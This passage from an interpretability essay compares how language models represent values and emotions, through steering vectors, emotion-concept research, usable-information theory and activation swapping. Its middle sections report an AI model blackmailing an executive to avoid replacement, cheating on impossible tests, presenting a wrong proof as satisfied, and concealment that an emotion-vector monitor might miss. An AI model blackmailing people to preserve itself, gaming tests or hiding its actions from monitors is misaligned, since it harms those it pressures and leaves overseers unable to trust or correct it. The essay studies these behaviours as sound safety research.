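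A function vector on the first version of this puzzle also produced the intended next state, in 64% of new cases. Its effect on behaviour seems roughly the same as the edit's, but the change it made to the activations was 2.2 times as large, had a typical cosine similarity of 0.25 with the edit, and lay mostly outside the part that held the record. Some of the methods for steering towards Schwartz values may work in a similar way, since they raised the target value without reproducing the structure of the other values.

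A comparable test for values would check whether the effect changes correctly with the situation. If a direction represents concern for security, steering the model along it should favour locking the door in one question and leaving it unlocked in another where locking it would be dangerous. A direction that only makes the word "lock" more likely would fail this test because it would favour locking the door in both questions.

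### Emotion or situation?

It can be unclear what a vector represents even when it has a large, specific effect in the expected direction. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters who felt each emotion, without naming the emotion. They averaged the activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text.

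Steering with these vectors changed how often the model blackmailed and cheated. In one test, the model learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. Adding the "desperate" vector at only 5% of the activation norm raised this to 72%, and subtracting it or adding the "calm" vector lowered it to zero. On coding tasks with impossible tests, the cheating rate was about 5% with the "desperate" vector suppressed and about 70% with it boosted.

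Sofroniew and colleagues call these representations functional emotions, meaning patterns of behaviour modelled on people under the influence of an emotion. They do not claim that the model feels anything. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, accepts the steering results but proposes another explanation, that the model may represent the kind of situation it is in, such as running out of options or being watched. Desperate characters in stories are usually trapped, so a vector built from those stories would capture being trapped as well as feeling desperate.

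In the toy model, let the first entry of h stand for desperation and the second for being trapped, and suppose the stories give the vector (0.6, 0.8). A model with readout weights of (0, 1) does not use the desperation entry, yet adding the vector changes its output by 0.8. If a larger model with the same readout weights separated the two ideas better, the stories might give (0.96, 0.28), and the effect would fall to 0.28. This would look like a change in the causal role of desperation, even though desperation has no effect in either model.

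Peiris's evidence comes mostly from the system card that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In tests of destructive behaviour, vectors for positive emotions made destructive actions more common, while vectors for negative emotions and for the trait of perfectionism made them less common. In another case, the "desperate" signal fell when the model settled on a trivial answer to an impossible proof, and "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as it presented the wrong result. Peiris also points out that steering Sonnet 4.5 towards "desperate" led to cheating with no visible distress, while steering it away from "calm" led to cheating with outbursts in capital letters.

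These observations fit the situational account but are weak evidence against the emotional one. People also feel relief at answers that turn out to be wrong, and a desperate person can cheat without showing any distress. Sofroniew and colleagues had already found that "happy" and "sad" both reduced blackmail, so they don't claim that positive or negative feeling alone decides the outcome. Peiris objects that the emotional account is hard to falsify because one can always name another emotion, but the same objection applies to the situational account, since one can just as easily name another situation.

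The tests Peiris proposes would help. Anthropic had used a sparse autoencoder to analyse episodes in which the model hid what it was doing, but reported no emotion readings for them. If the emotion vectors stayed flat while features for concealment were active, a monitor based on those vectors would miss that behaviour. For the cheating episodes, one could check whether features related to the shortcut become active before the "desperate" vector does.

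Both tests only compare readings, so they can't show what drives the behaviour. Researchers could get closer to an answer by intervening. They could build a second vector from stories about trapped characters who stay calm, subtract the part of the "desperate" vector that lies along the second one, and steer the model with what remains. Han and colleagues used the same subtraction to separate prompted values from intrinsic ones.

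### Information a model could use

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) seems to contradict all of this by proving that two networks with similar representations are also functionally similar. The paper defines two representations as similar if neither contains information about the input that the other lacks, and as functionally similar for a task if neither contains information about the right answer that the other lacks. The first similarity guarantees the second because the right answer depends only on the input.

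There is no contradiction, because "functional" here refers to what an ideal readout could extract from the representation, not to what the network's own readout does. Models A and B in the toy example have identical hidden vectors, so they are functionally similar in this sense for every task, but steering affects only one of them. Almudévar and Ortega state that two networks can meet their definition and still make different predictions.

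They also prove a version for limited readouts, such as linear ones, using a measure called usable information, which counts only what a permitted type of readout can extract. This version supports the narrower conclusion that if a small and a large model have similar representations in this sense, and a linear probe can detect upcoming refusals in one, then an equally good linear probe exists for the other.

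Networks that solve a task equally well don't necessarily have similar representations, since they can keep different information about everything else. Similarity on a coarse task also doesn't ensure similarity on a finer one. For example, two models could carry the same information about whether a request is harmful but different information about what kind of harm it involves. In comparisons of 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers, none of them transformers, pairs with very similar representations almost always passed the functional test, but many pairs without similar representations passed it too.

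### Swapping activity between models

Another approach makes behaviour part of the comparison from the start. Researchers can learn a translation between two models' activations, swap activity through it and test whether the receiving model behaves as it should. Satchel Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, does this in four steps:

1. For each model, learn a rotation that gathers the information relevant to the behaviour into a few dimensions.
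2. Run the two models on different inputs.
3. Replace those few dimensions in one model with the corresponding ones from the other, and rotate back.
4. Check whether the receiving model now gives the answer that the transplanted information implies.

Grant repeats the swap in every direction, including within each model, and reports the accuracy of the worst direction. This is a much harder test to pass than geometric similarity. In one experiment, a recurrent network and a small transformer both learned to count symbols and then produce the same number of responses. Two standard correlation-based measures probably overstated how similar their hidden states were. Swapping the states worked poorly because the recurrent network keeps a running count, while the transformer recomputes the count at every step. The measures could also understate similarity. One gave a low score to the input layers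 of two recurrent networks that differed only in random seed, although swaps between them worked well.

Model stitching also translates activations from one network to another, but it replaces the whole vector, so the translation can draw on information that the first model encodes but never uses. In the counting task, stitching was almost perfect when the translation passed through only two dimensions, whereas Grant's method needed about four. A stitching test could therefore find a shared value representation in two models when only one model's behaviour depends on it.

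Grant comes closest to studying values in comparing toxic and non-toxic versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Swaps between two toxic versions worked better than swaps between a toxic and a non-toxic one, but swaps between two non-toxic versions were not significantly better than mixed ones. All the versions came from the same original model, so they may have inherited whatever they share.

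None of these studies has swapped a value representation between two sizes of a language model. The direction for giving in would be a natural candidate. A researcher could take the relevant dimensions from a conversation in which Qwen 2.5 7B is about to change its answer, put them into the 14B model in a conversation where it would normally keep its answer, and see whether it gives in. The reverse swap would test the 7B model.

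The method learns its rotations by trying to make the swaps work, so a success would need the same checks as Aamir and Bin Adil's probes, with new questions and shuffled labels. Grant also acknowledges that the method isn't guaranteed to remove activity unrelated to the behaviour. Even a perfect swap would show only that the two models can exchange the information, not how much either one normally depends on it.
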